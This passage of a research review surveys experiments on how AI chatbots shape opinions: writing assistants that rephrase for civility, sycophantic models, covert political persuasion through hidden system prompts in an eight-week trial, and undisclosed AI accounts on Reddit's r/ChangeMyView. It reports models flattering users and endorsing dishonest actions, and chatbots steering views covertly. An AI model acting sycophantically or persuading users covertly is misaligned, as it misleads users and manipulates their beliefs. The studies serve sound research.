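The two findings are therefore compatible. An assistant that knows which side someone is on tends to overstate that person's view, while one that doesn't know tends to supply a balanced view that the person may not hold. Someone 60% in favour of a policy could come across as a firm supporter or as undecided, depending on what they told the assistant. A good test would randomly assign people to write with or without AI, and vary whether those using AI tell it their opinion first.

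The studies also differ on whether people feel that the resulting text represents them. Many of the British writers said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own did, whereas the heavy users in America said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. Those users were still as satisfied with their essays as people who had written alone. People can evidently feel that a text expresses their view accurately without sounding like them.

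### Making arguments more civil

AI assistants make people sound friendlier even when nobody asks them to, and some researchers have tried to use this in political arguments. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 Americans and paired supporters of stricter gun laws with people who disagreed. In some of the online conversations, one of the two had a GPT-3 assistant. It intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, and then a message at every other turn, and offered three rephrasings. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that their view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them, or send the original.

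Writers accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Their conversation partners rated the conversations about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. The partners also became more willing to let political opponents make their case, by about 2.5 points, or 6 if the conversation was long enough for all four planned interventions. The writers who used the assistant did not find their conversations better, but their tolerance of opponents rose by a similar amount.

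People's views on gun laws changed no more than in conversations without the assistant. This contrasts sharply with the autocomplete experiments, probably because Williams-Ceci's assistant gave people arguments for one side, while the one here gave them courteous ways to put the arguments they already had. This assistant did make people more tolerant of their opponents, as the researchers intended. Few people would object to that, but it shows that even an assistant that changes only tone can influence what people think. The increase in tolerance had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later.

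Argyle and colleagues also checked that the suggestions had not changed the subject of the messages, but a suggestion can keep the subject and still change what the writer says about it. For example, rewriting "Background checks save lives" as "I see why background checks worry you, but I think they save lives" adds a concession that the writer may not have intended.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a mock social network where 355 Americans discussed abortion, climate change or immigration with AI-run accounts. For about half the participants, GPT-4.1 checked every post for intellectual humility, meaning a willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. If a post showed too little, the software held it back and suggested improvements. The writer could then revise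 the post or publish it unchanged.

The posts became humbler, by as much as if one arrogant post in four had become neutral. People did not post any less, which matters to companies that depend on user activity. They also did not rate themselves as any humbler afterwards, so the advice seems to have changed their writing but not how they saw themselves. The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because GPT-4.1 both judged the posts during the experiment and scored the results. Some people may have learned how to get a good rating from the model, which is not quite the same as writing humbly. When the researchers compared its ratings with those of human judges, they found that it had classed about 40% of the humble posts as neutral.

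### Talking to people after they have been abusive

These experiments used paid volunteers, who may be more open to advice than the people who cause most of the trouble online. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead contacted users whose comments had been removed for being abusive, working with the moderators of seven large communities on Reddit, a discussion site, between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited these users to talk privately with a chatbot about how they behaved online, without offering payment or rephrasing anything the users wrote.

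About 12% of those invited, or 893 people, agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group that had no contact with the chatbot. The first version of the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment. Many became defensive or found it condescending, and 29% of the conversations included some hostility. A second version asked more general questions about online discussion. The share of conversations that included hostility fell to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. Some people apologised, and some asked for advice.

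The conversations had no detectable effect on people's later behavior. Over the next four weeks, those who had talked to the chatbot were about as abusive as the control group, and moderators removed their comments about as often. People who had seemed thoughtful in conversation did not improve more than those who had been hostile. One reason may be that the thoughtful ones had rarely been abusive before, so they had little room to improve. People may also have known that they should behave better, as several told the chatbot, but lost their temper again anyway.

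Together with the gun-law conversations, this suggests that AI can more easily improve a message while someone is writing it than improve the person's habits. The comparison is uncertain because the two experiments differ in many ways, including their participants and how they measured success. But if it is right, civility that depends on an assistant will end when the assistant stops correcting people.

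### When correction takes away someone's voice

One of the Reddit users told the chatbot that its purpose was to make everyone talk "mush", and so end up "controlling our thoughts via controlling our speech". The evidence on tone offers little support for the claim about controlling thoughts. Politer messages did not change anyone's opinion of gun laws, and humbler posts did not change people's opinion of themselves. An assistant that supplies arguments poses a greater risk of controlling what people think than one that changes their tone.

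But a person's message can lose something even if their thoughts stay the same. D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that civility can mean suppressing justified anger, and that people may then put up with injustice they should oppose. When a parent who has lost a child in a shooting writes to lawmakers about gun laws, anger is part of the message, and a polite version would give a false idea of how the parent feels. D'Alonzo and colleagues prefer humility as a goal partly for this reason, since a person can be furious and still listen. They also acknowledge the worry that making humble people humbler could leave more room for arrogant people.

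Correction is most useful when the writer wants something that tone can help with, such as getting an opponent to keep reading, and when the change doesn't alter the claim. The gun-law assistant came close to this. It showed people their own message beside the alternatives, and they rejected a third of its suggestions. But the right to refuse is not enough alone. The British writers could also refuse, but they still approved paragraphs that overstated their opinions in a way most of them said they did not want. Unwanted changes are easier to spot in one short message than in a fluent 120-word paragraph.

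Who sets the standard also matters. In the humility experiment, the software held back neutral posts as well as arrogant ones, and 170 of the 175 people assigned to receive advice had at least one post held back. The researchers' guide to arrogance gives, as an example of tribal language, a post saying that a criminal who leads one party is trying to break American democracy while the other party tries to stop him. That post could be prejudice or a fair warning, depending on whether it is true, which a check for humility does not assess. In this small experiment, writers could publish their posts anyway. A platform that applied the same check to millions of people would advise nearly all of them to change something they had written.

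## Experiments with chatbots that agree too readily

A chatbot can also mislead people by correcting them too little. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of one person who asks whether films are getting longer and another who asks whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot will probably tell both that they have noticed something real. Both may become more certain as a result, even though at least one of them is wrong and nobody has decided what either should believe.

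### Why chatbots agree

Sycophancy comes largely from post-training, because the training software scores each reply partly on what people like. For example, if a user shares a business plan, one reply might call it exciting while another points out that the rent exceeds the expected income. If users tend to approve of the first kind of reply, training will make it more common, because the score doesn't distinguish approval of flattery from approval of good advice.

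Batista and Griffiths suggest other possible causes. A model may treat a stated opinion as a request for supporting examples, or it may favour text that fits what the user has already written because it first learned to continue text plausibly.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and soon withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

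Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so it went ahead. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

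OpenAI had relied on users' approval to judge the model, but the model's fault was that it tailored its answers to win approval. The episode shows that a company can make a chatbot much more sycophantic without intending to, but nobody measured how the update affected users' beliefs.

Milder sycophancy is common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as lying about when one had sent documents.

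Newer models have the same tendency. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages about economic decisions to 102 models, including the leading ones of September 2026. Each message indicated which choice the user was leaning toward, and every model gave more arguments for that choice than against it. They found no clear trend in sycophancy since 2024.

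### How agreement can pass for evidence

Even a perfectly logical person can be misled by a chatbot that agrees with everything. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that her landlord is or isn't overcharging her. She describes her suspicion to a chatbot, which gives three replies that support her. She thinks each reply is twice as likely if he is overcharging her than if he isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, each reply doubles her odds. After three replies, they have risen from 1-to-1 to 8-to-1, which is a confidence of 8 ÷ 9, or 89%.

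But the chatbot would have supported her whatever the landlord was doing, so she should have multiplied her odds by one after each reply and stayed at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths make this argument more generally. In their model, a person forms a hypothesis *h*\* and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h*\* and return examples drawn from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one returns examples drawn from the world as it would be if *h*\* were true. The person can't tell the difference and updates as if the examples were unbiased. As a result, the person's confidence settles on the hypothesis they first stated, instead of gradually settling on the one that best fits reality. This can happen even if the person isn't stubborn or prone to wishful thinking.

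The model also predicts that sycophancy will not change a group's average opinion. Suppose 100 tenants are each 50% sure that they are overpaying. Half happen to ask whether they are paying too much, and half ask whether they have found a bargain. After three agreeable replies, the first half are 89% sure that they are overpaying and the second half are only 11% sure, so the average is still 50% even though nobody is undecided any more.

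All of this depends on people taking the replies at face value. A tenant who knew that the chatbot always agrees would learn nothing from its agreement and would not be misled.

### A guessing game

Batista and Griffiths tested their model with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their guess and how confident they were, and the chatbot gave them another set of numbers that followed the rule. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that chose these numbers in different ways.

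| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However GPT-5.1 normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 behaved much like the chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule, and those who did not find it at least had reason to doubt their guess. Contradicting people helped less than showing them random examples, perhaps because a counterexample can suggest another wrong rule. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 2-8-14 may switch to "goes up in equal steps".

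Another group used a chatbot that was told to praise people's thinking but not told which numbers to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the normal GPT-5.1. This suggests that the one-sided examples, rather than the compliments, made people less likely to find the rule. The examples were all true, in that they followed the rule, so a chatbot can make people more confident in a mistake without telling them anything false.

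About 16% of the people who saw random examples left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. If the most confused people left, the results somewhat exaggerate the benefit of random examples, though the benefit is too large for dropouts to explain all of it. A more serious limitation is that people don't care much about a rule for even numbers. They may be harder to influence on subjects they have thought about for years, or easier because they want to be right.

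### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, which people do care about, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up the chatbot either to take the user's side, about as often as commercial models do, or to disapprove. An earlier version of the paper reported only two of the three experiments, with 1,604 people.

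In the real conflicts, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were two to three times as large in one of the imagined disputes, where people had no memories of their own to compare with the chatbot's reply. Participants also wrote messages to the other person. About 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved of their behaviour apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had approved.

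Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no detectable difference to people's judgements. It also made no difference whether participants thought an AI or a human had written the reply, even though they trusted the supposed human more. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from this influence.

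People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic chatbot. They trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues describe this as promoting dependence, but a stated intention after a single conversation is weak evidence of that.

None of the experiments included a group that received no advice, so the sycophantic chatbot may have hardened people's attitudes, the critical one may have softened them, or both. The researchers had considered a neutral chatbot, but people often took neutral replies as approval. The results show that people who talk to a sycophantic chatbot are less likely to apologise than people who talk to a critical one, but not whether they would have done better to talk to nobody.

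### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control, challenged another group's, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

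*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small, roughly like moving from 80 to 83 on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers.

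The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. Some chatbots backed up their agreement or disagreement with facts, and others only agreed or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for the more extreme attitudes, and validation for how much people enjoyed the conversation. This matches the result of the guessing game, where compliments alone seemed to do little harm.

People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after using the validating chatbot.

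*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports another experiment, in which 1,968 people discussed issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy with GPT-4. The researchers told GPT-4 to strengthen the person's view, weaken it, or talk about something non-political. Conversations meant to weaken people's views made them less confident in those views for up to 21 days, while those meant to strengthen them had no detectable effect.

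The two studies reached the same conclusion about weakening people's views but not about strengthening them. Sample size probably does not explain the difference. If the 1,968 people were split evenly and their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the study would usually have detected a 4-point rise in confidence. The choice of issues may matter more. One study used guns and abortion, which are tied to party identity, so people may have enjoyed hearing new support for their side. The other used issues that were still developing. The models also differed, and a chatbot that strengthens views mainly through one-sided facts must find facts the person has not already heard.

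### Advice that brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophantic advice makes people's decisions more extreme. Each of the 1,510 American participants faced 10 of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing, or estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and was about as sycophantic as commercial products, with 62% of its arguments supporting the person's leaning.

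Without a chatbot, the average decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82% thought the advice would push people further apart, although the survey had first drawn their attention to sycophancy.

Some of the convergence may be an artefact. If a conversation only makes people choose more erratically, the two groups' averages will also move closer, especially when there are only two options. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choice in three two-option tasks with people's certainty about it, the convergence fell to 0.13 SD. But the chatbot also reduced people's mistakes by 0.12 SD on tasks with a correct answer, which random errors would not have done.

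The most likely explanation is that a biased adviser can still be informative. If 62% of the arguments favoured the person's leaning, 38% did not, and some of those may have been new to the person. People may also have allowed for the bias. Someone who expects about six supporting arguments out of ten learns little from hearing six, but has reason to doubt their view if they hear only four. This would explain why people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, though the researchers did not test the explanation directly.

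When the chatbot was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning, 77% of its arguments were supportive and almost all of the convergence disappeared. The two groups ended up about as far apart as if they had never talked to a chatbot. The added sycophancy therefore removed the benefit of the advice, but it did not make people's decisions more extreme than they would have been without a chatbot.

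### Do people want more agreement?

If people prefer sycophantic chatbots, companies have a reason to make them. Cheng's and Rathje's teams found that people prefer chatbots that agree with them to ones that disapprove of or challenge them, but this does not mean that people want chatbots to agree more than they already do. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary version.

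Naveed and Fain found much the same in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026). They tested four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the default version had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge, but they differed when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The version told to prioritize accuracy finished with 82% of its answers correct, the default version with 60% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%.

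In the first of two studies, 200 people each discussed three proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions. On five-point scales, the accurate version scored 3.7 for both respect and trust, while the strongly sycophantic one scored 4.5 for respect and the default scored 4.3 for trust. But people did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the default.

Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap. Accuracy was tested separately from the conversations, so the gap does not mean that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accurate version was also told to point out problems in people's reasoning, so people may have disliked its manner more than its independence. A version that disagreed warmly might have scored better.

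The version had no detectable effect on how often people changed their opinions, which happened in 36% to 39% of discussions in every group. People lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% of those with the default, but this difference is less certain because the researchers compared many outcomes. With about 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. In the second study, 198 people asked for feedback on emails they had written. Those with the accurate version added more words to their drafts, but their final emails were no better.

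Companies therefore seem to have little reason to make chatbots either more or less sycophantic. However, ratings after a few minutes are a poor guide to what keeps people using a chatbot for months. The trial users in April 2025 liked the more sycophantic GPT-4o, though they may also have liked other changes in that update.

### What the comparisons have in common

The experiments seem to disagree about whether sycophancy is harmful partly because they compared it with different things.

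| Study | Sycophantic chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary | Random examples | Fewer found the rule |
| Cheng and colleagues | Set up to approve | Chatbot that disapproved | Surer they were right |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Chat about pets | Slightly more extreme |
| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary | Chat about pets | No clear change in extremity |
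| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Told to strengthen views | Non-political chat | No clear change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chat | Closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to be more sycophantic | No chat | No clear change |

A sycophantic chatbot looks harmful when compared with a critical or unbiased adviser. But people who talked to an ordinary chatbot did not end up more extreme than people who had no relevant conversation in any of these experiments, and in one they ended up less extreme. The first comparison shows what people lose because chatbots are sycophantic, and the second shows whether people would be better off without chatbots.

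The harm sycophancy does also depends on the subject. Even a sycophantic chatbot can give someone estimating a tax bill some of the information they lack. But someone who has quarrelled with a sister mostly lacks the sister's side of the story, which a sycophantic chatbot tends to leave out. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm in politics and personal conflicts than in their economic tasks.

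### Entrenching a view and implanting one

A sycophantic chatbot can make people surer of what they already believe, whereas the chatbots that argued openly for a position got people to believe something they had not believed before. This difference matters for the fear that someone could use AI to control public opinion. If 60% of people support a policy and a chatbot agrees with everyone, 60% will still support it afterwards. Such a chatbot would not help a government that wanted to turn the public against the policy, though it might make both sides less willing to compromise.

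The distinction is less clear when a view has barely formed. If a man has a passing suspicion that his colleagues are plotting against him, and a chatbot raises his confidence from 50% to 89%, it has nearly given him a new belief, even though he chose its direction. None of these experiments tracked people with faint suspicions over weeks of conversation, so the evidence on such cases has to come from records of real chats.

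An operator could also use sycophancy to steer opinion by having a chatbot agree with only one side. Suppose a chatbot validated everyone who supported gun control and challenged everyone who opposed it. If the effects Iyer reports held for both sides, supporters would become 2.68 points more supportive and opponents 2.28 points less opposed. With equal numbers on each side, average opinion would move about 2.5 points towards gun control. Supporters would probably notice nothing, since people see a chatbot that validates them as unbiased, but opponents would be much more likely to complain, because people see one that challenges them as highly biased.

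## Field experiments on persuasion in everyday use

People who use a chatbot at home choose the subject, such as a recipe, a cover letter or a spreadsheet. A company that wanted to change their political views would have to wait for politics to come up or have the chatbot raise it. In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Those experiments measured the effect of a persuasive conversation, but not how often one would take place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

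### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

The researchers built a chatbot service, with web search, a voice mode and a phone app, so that people could use it instead of ChatGPT. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the service, and the researchers paid them to do weekly tasks such as planning a trip. Average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

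In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, they secretly instructed the chatbot, through its system prompt, to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone), whether they supported or opposed the policy. The chatbot could bring up the policy only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two.

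The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income after the eight weeks, like the conversations in the survey experiments. This conversation was part of the final survey, which 514 of the 632 answered. This let the researchers compare covert and overt persuasion on the same issue and among similar people.

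Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views about it, it appeals to some people in both parties, and conversations about many everyday subjects can lead to it. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a remedy for jobs lost to AI.

### How rarely the subject came up

The researchers had expected the chatbot to raise basic income with nearly everyone in the covert group. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third, even though the researchers paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations. They then added a story about the economy to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on its home page. All three groups saw these additions, so the comparison remained fair.

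By the end of the trial, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. Without the additions, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks. The chatbot raised the policy in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. It would have had fewer chances to raise most other political issues, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and abortion in only 0.04%. A chatbot that raised an issue in unrelated conversations would reach more people, but users would notice, as they did when Grok brought up South African politics.

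### A tenth of the effect

The covert chatbot moved opinions 0.034 SD in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved them 0.36 SD, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues calculated that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant only because the researchers had preregistered a test for movement in one direction. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.07 SD, and the 1-point shift in votes could easily be due to chance. None of the seven weekly surveys during the trial detected an effect, although they included only one of the final survey's three questions.

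Even so, a company can reach its own users at almost no cost. If 10 million voters used such a chatbot, a shift of 1 percentage point would be 100,000 votes, which could decide a close election. But votes for candidates are usually harder to change than opinions on a policy people have seldom thought about, so the effect in an election would probably be smaller.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

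As in Zaller's two-step model, the covert chatbot had to reach people before it could convince them, and those it didn't reach pulled the average effect towards zero. The researchers could correct for this because, among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. The 60% figure is higher because it includes conversations in which the chatbot mentioned basic income without arguing that side. If the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the argument, its effect on those who did was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. That is twice the overall effect but only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation, so the covert chatbot's failure to reach some people does not fully explain the gap between the two.

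Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in covert conversations, compared with 212 in overt ones. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, the two models that ran the service, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, had larger effects when they discussed basic income directly, moving opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 SD.

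Timing probably accounts for some of the gap too. People answered the survey immediately after the overt conversation, whereas those in the covert group might have read the chatbot's argument weeks earlier. In the *Science* experiments, GPT-4o's effect faded to about 40% of its original size after a month. If the overt effect faded as much, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14. The covert effect was also larger, at 0.10 SD, among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to make its argument in the 24 hours before the survey. Fading would produce this pattern, although those people may also have been easier to persuade than the others. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure how long both effects lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

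A pilot on the same service suggests that covert persuasion works better when people are already discussing the subject. The shopping experiment fits this explanation, because its participants had come to the chatbot to choose a book. In the pilot, researchers paid participants during the first month to talk to the chatbot about social media. For a random half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions 0.17 SD further in favour of social media than the balanced one did. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and too small to detect after nine weeks. The most persistent change was in whether people thought scientists agree that social media is harmful.

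The trial provides little evidence on whether the effects of frequent mentions would add up. The researchers used conversations from the first month to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Across the trial, an average of 1.2 such conversations produced an effect of 0.034 SD, or about 0.03 SD each. One extra conversation would be expected to add about 0.03 SD, which is too little to detect when comparing thirds of the sample.

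### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more suspicious of their chatbot than people with the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also less willing to recommend the service, by 0.13 points, and to keep using it, by 0.14 points.

These differences suggest that covert persuasion could drive customers away, but the evidence is limited. The covert group trusted the service as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The researchers were also paying people to keep chatting, so the trial could not show whether real customers would leave.

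The overt conversation aroused more than ten times as much suspicion as the covert chatbot and had about ten times the effect. Hiding the persuasion therefore did not give the chatbot more influence for the same amount of suspicion. If a company told its chatbot to argue harder, users might like the replies less. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the covert chatbot to mention basic income and had DeepSeek answer them again with the overt instruction. No users saw the new replies, but software that predicts which replies people prefer scored them 0.41 standard deviations lower.

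### What a more determined company might do

The trial tested one issue and one cautious instruction. A company could also train its model to be more persuasive, which can have a large effect according to the *Science* experiments, or have it draw on slanted sources when it searches the web. Participants had agreed that they might encounter persuasion, so they may have been more on guard than a company's users, who would not know of the possibility. Participants had also used the service for only a month before the covert persuasion began, and people may trust a chatbot more after relying on it for years.

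Other features of the trial probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose a favourable issue, paid people to chat and added prompts about the economy. The participants were also unusual. Fewer than one in 1,000 invited voters signed up, and those who took part were more likely than registered voters in general to be Democrats and to vote.

A company would also usually want to push everyone in the same direction. In the trial, the covert chatbot moved opponents of basic income 0.057 SD towards it but moved supporters only 0.022 SD away from it. The covert chatbot had fewer natural openings to argue against basic income, and it often began by conceding the policy's benefits. Supporters were not more stubborn, since the overt conversation moved them further than it moved opponents. If the 0.057 SD figure is right, a company promoting basic income would do somewhat better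 than the overall average suggests, but the effect would still be small.

The trial is therefore good evidence that occasional hidden remarks change opinions very little. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a user asks a chatbot how to vote, because politics is then already the topic. Such requests are rare, but the people who make them may be ready to act on the answer.

### Repeated conversations

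Two other studies followed people through several conversations, though neither tested covert political persuasion. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed the same subject every time, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. After each conversation, they rated how convinced they still were of their original arguments and how much the chatbot had changed their views.

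People who started out highly convinced mostly stayed that way. Some nevertheless reported, particularly those who trusted language models more, that the conversations had changed their views.

The study does not support the word "only" in its title. Carrillo and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they cannot tell whether the conversations changed people's convictions, strengthened them or did neither. They also did not randomly vary trust. People who trust chatbots may be easier to persuade, or they may just be more willing to say that a chatbot persuaded them. In the first three rounds, the software offered participants ready-made challenges such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which may have made them more critical than ordinary users.

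*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), another Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot that knows its users gains more influence over time. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, or one with no personal information.

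As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice. Personal information made no detectable difference to how close they felt, and at first it made them less receptive to advice, perhaps because a chatbot that seemed to know them too soon felt intrusive. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend or an expert.

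Familiarity may therefore matter more than a profile of the user, but advice about a difficult brother differs from political argument, and five days is a short time. Akbulut and colleagues also had no comparison group without a chatbot. In the basic income trial, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who already trusted the service and 0.021 SD among those who did not, but that difference could be due to chance.

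### The cost of starting a conversation

A campaign without its own popular chatbot has to pay to bring people to one. Chen and colleagues' cost estimates, released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, depend on how the campaign recruits people and how much of the effect lasts. Their chatbot raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained roughly a month later. A campaign would therefore need about 20 conversations for each person still persuaded after a month.

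| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The video in their experiment also had a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points, but they reduced this by 99% for advertisements, to 0.05 points. A campaign would then need 2,000 views at 5 cents each, or $100, to persuade one person. They made no such reduction for the chatbot, even though people who came from Meta engaged with it less than the paid survey participants did. If it were half as persuasive for them, the two Meta estimates would double to $106 and $148, and the chatbot would no longer be cheaper than the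 video. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* adds that scepticism about AI could weaken the effect outside surveys.

Newer models could lower the cost. In the 2026 comparison with campaign advertisements, chatbots raised support for the same policy on college fees by 20.3 points. If the same fraction of that increase lasted, the lowest cost estimate would fall from $48 to about $31.

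Chen and colleagues' cheapest method, however, cannot reach many people. The survey panel has about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and, at the rate in the table, win about 21,000 votes.

### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

A campaign can reach an audience without paying for one by joining arguments people are already having. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly joined such arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, even partly, they award it a symbol called a delta.

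The researchers' unsigned summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how their AI-run accounts replied to posts. The software chose posts that did not require knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned each to one of three types of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third type, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software produced 16 drafts, a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

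Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and the third type 9%, compared with 3% for comments by ordinary members.

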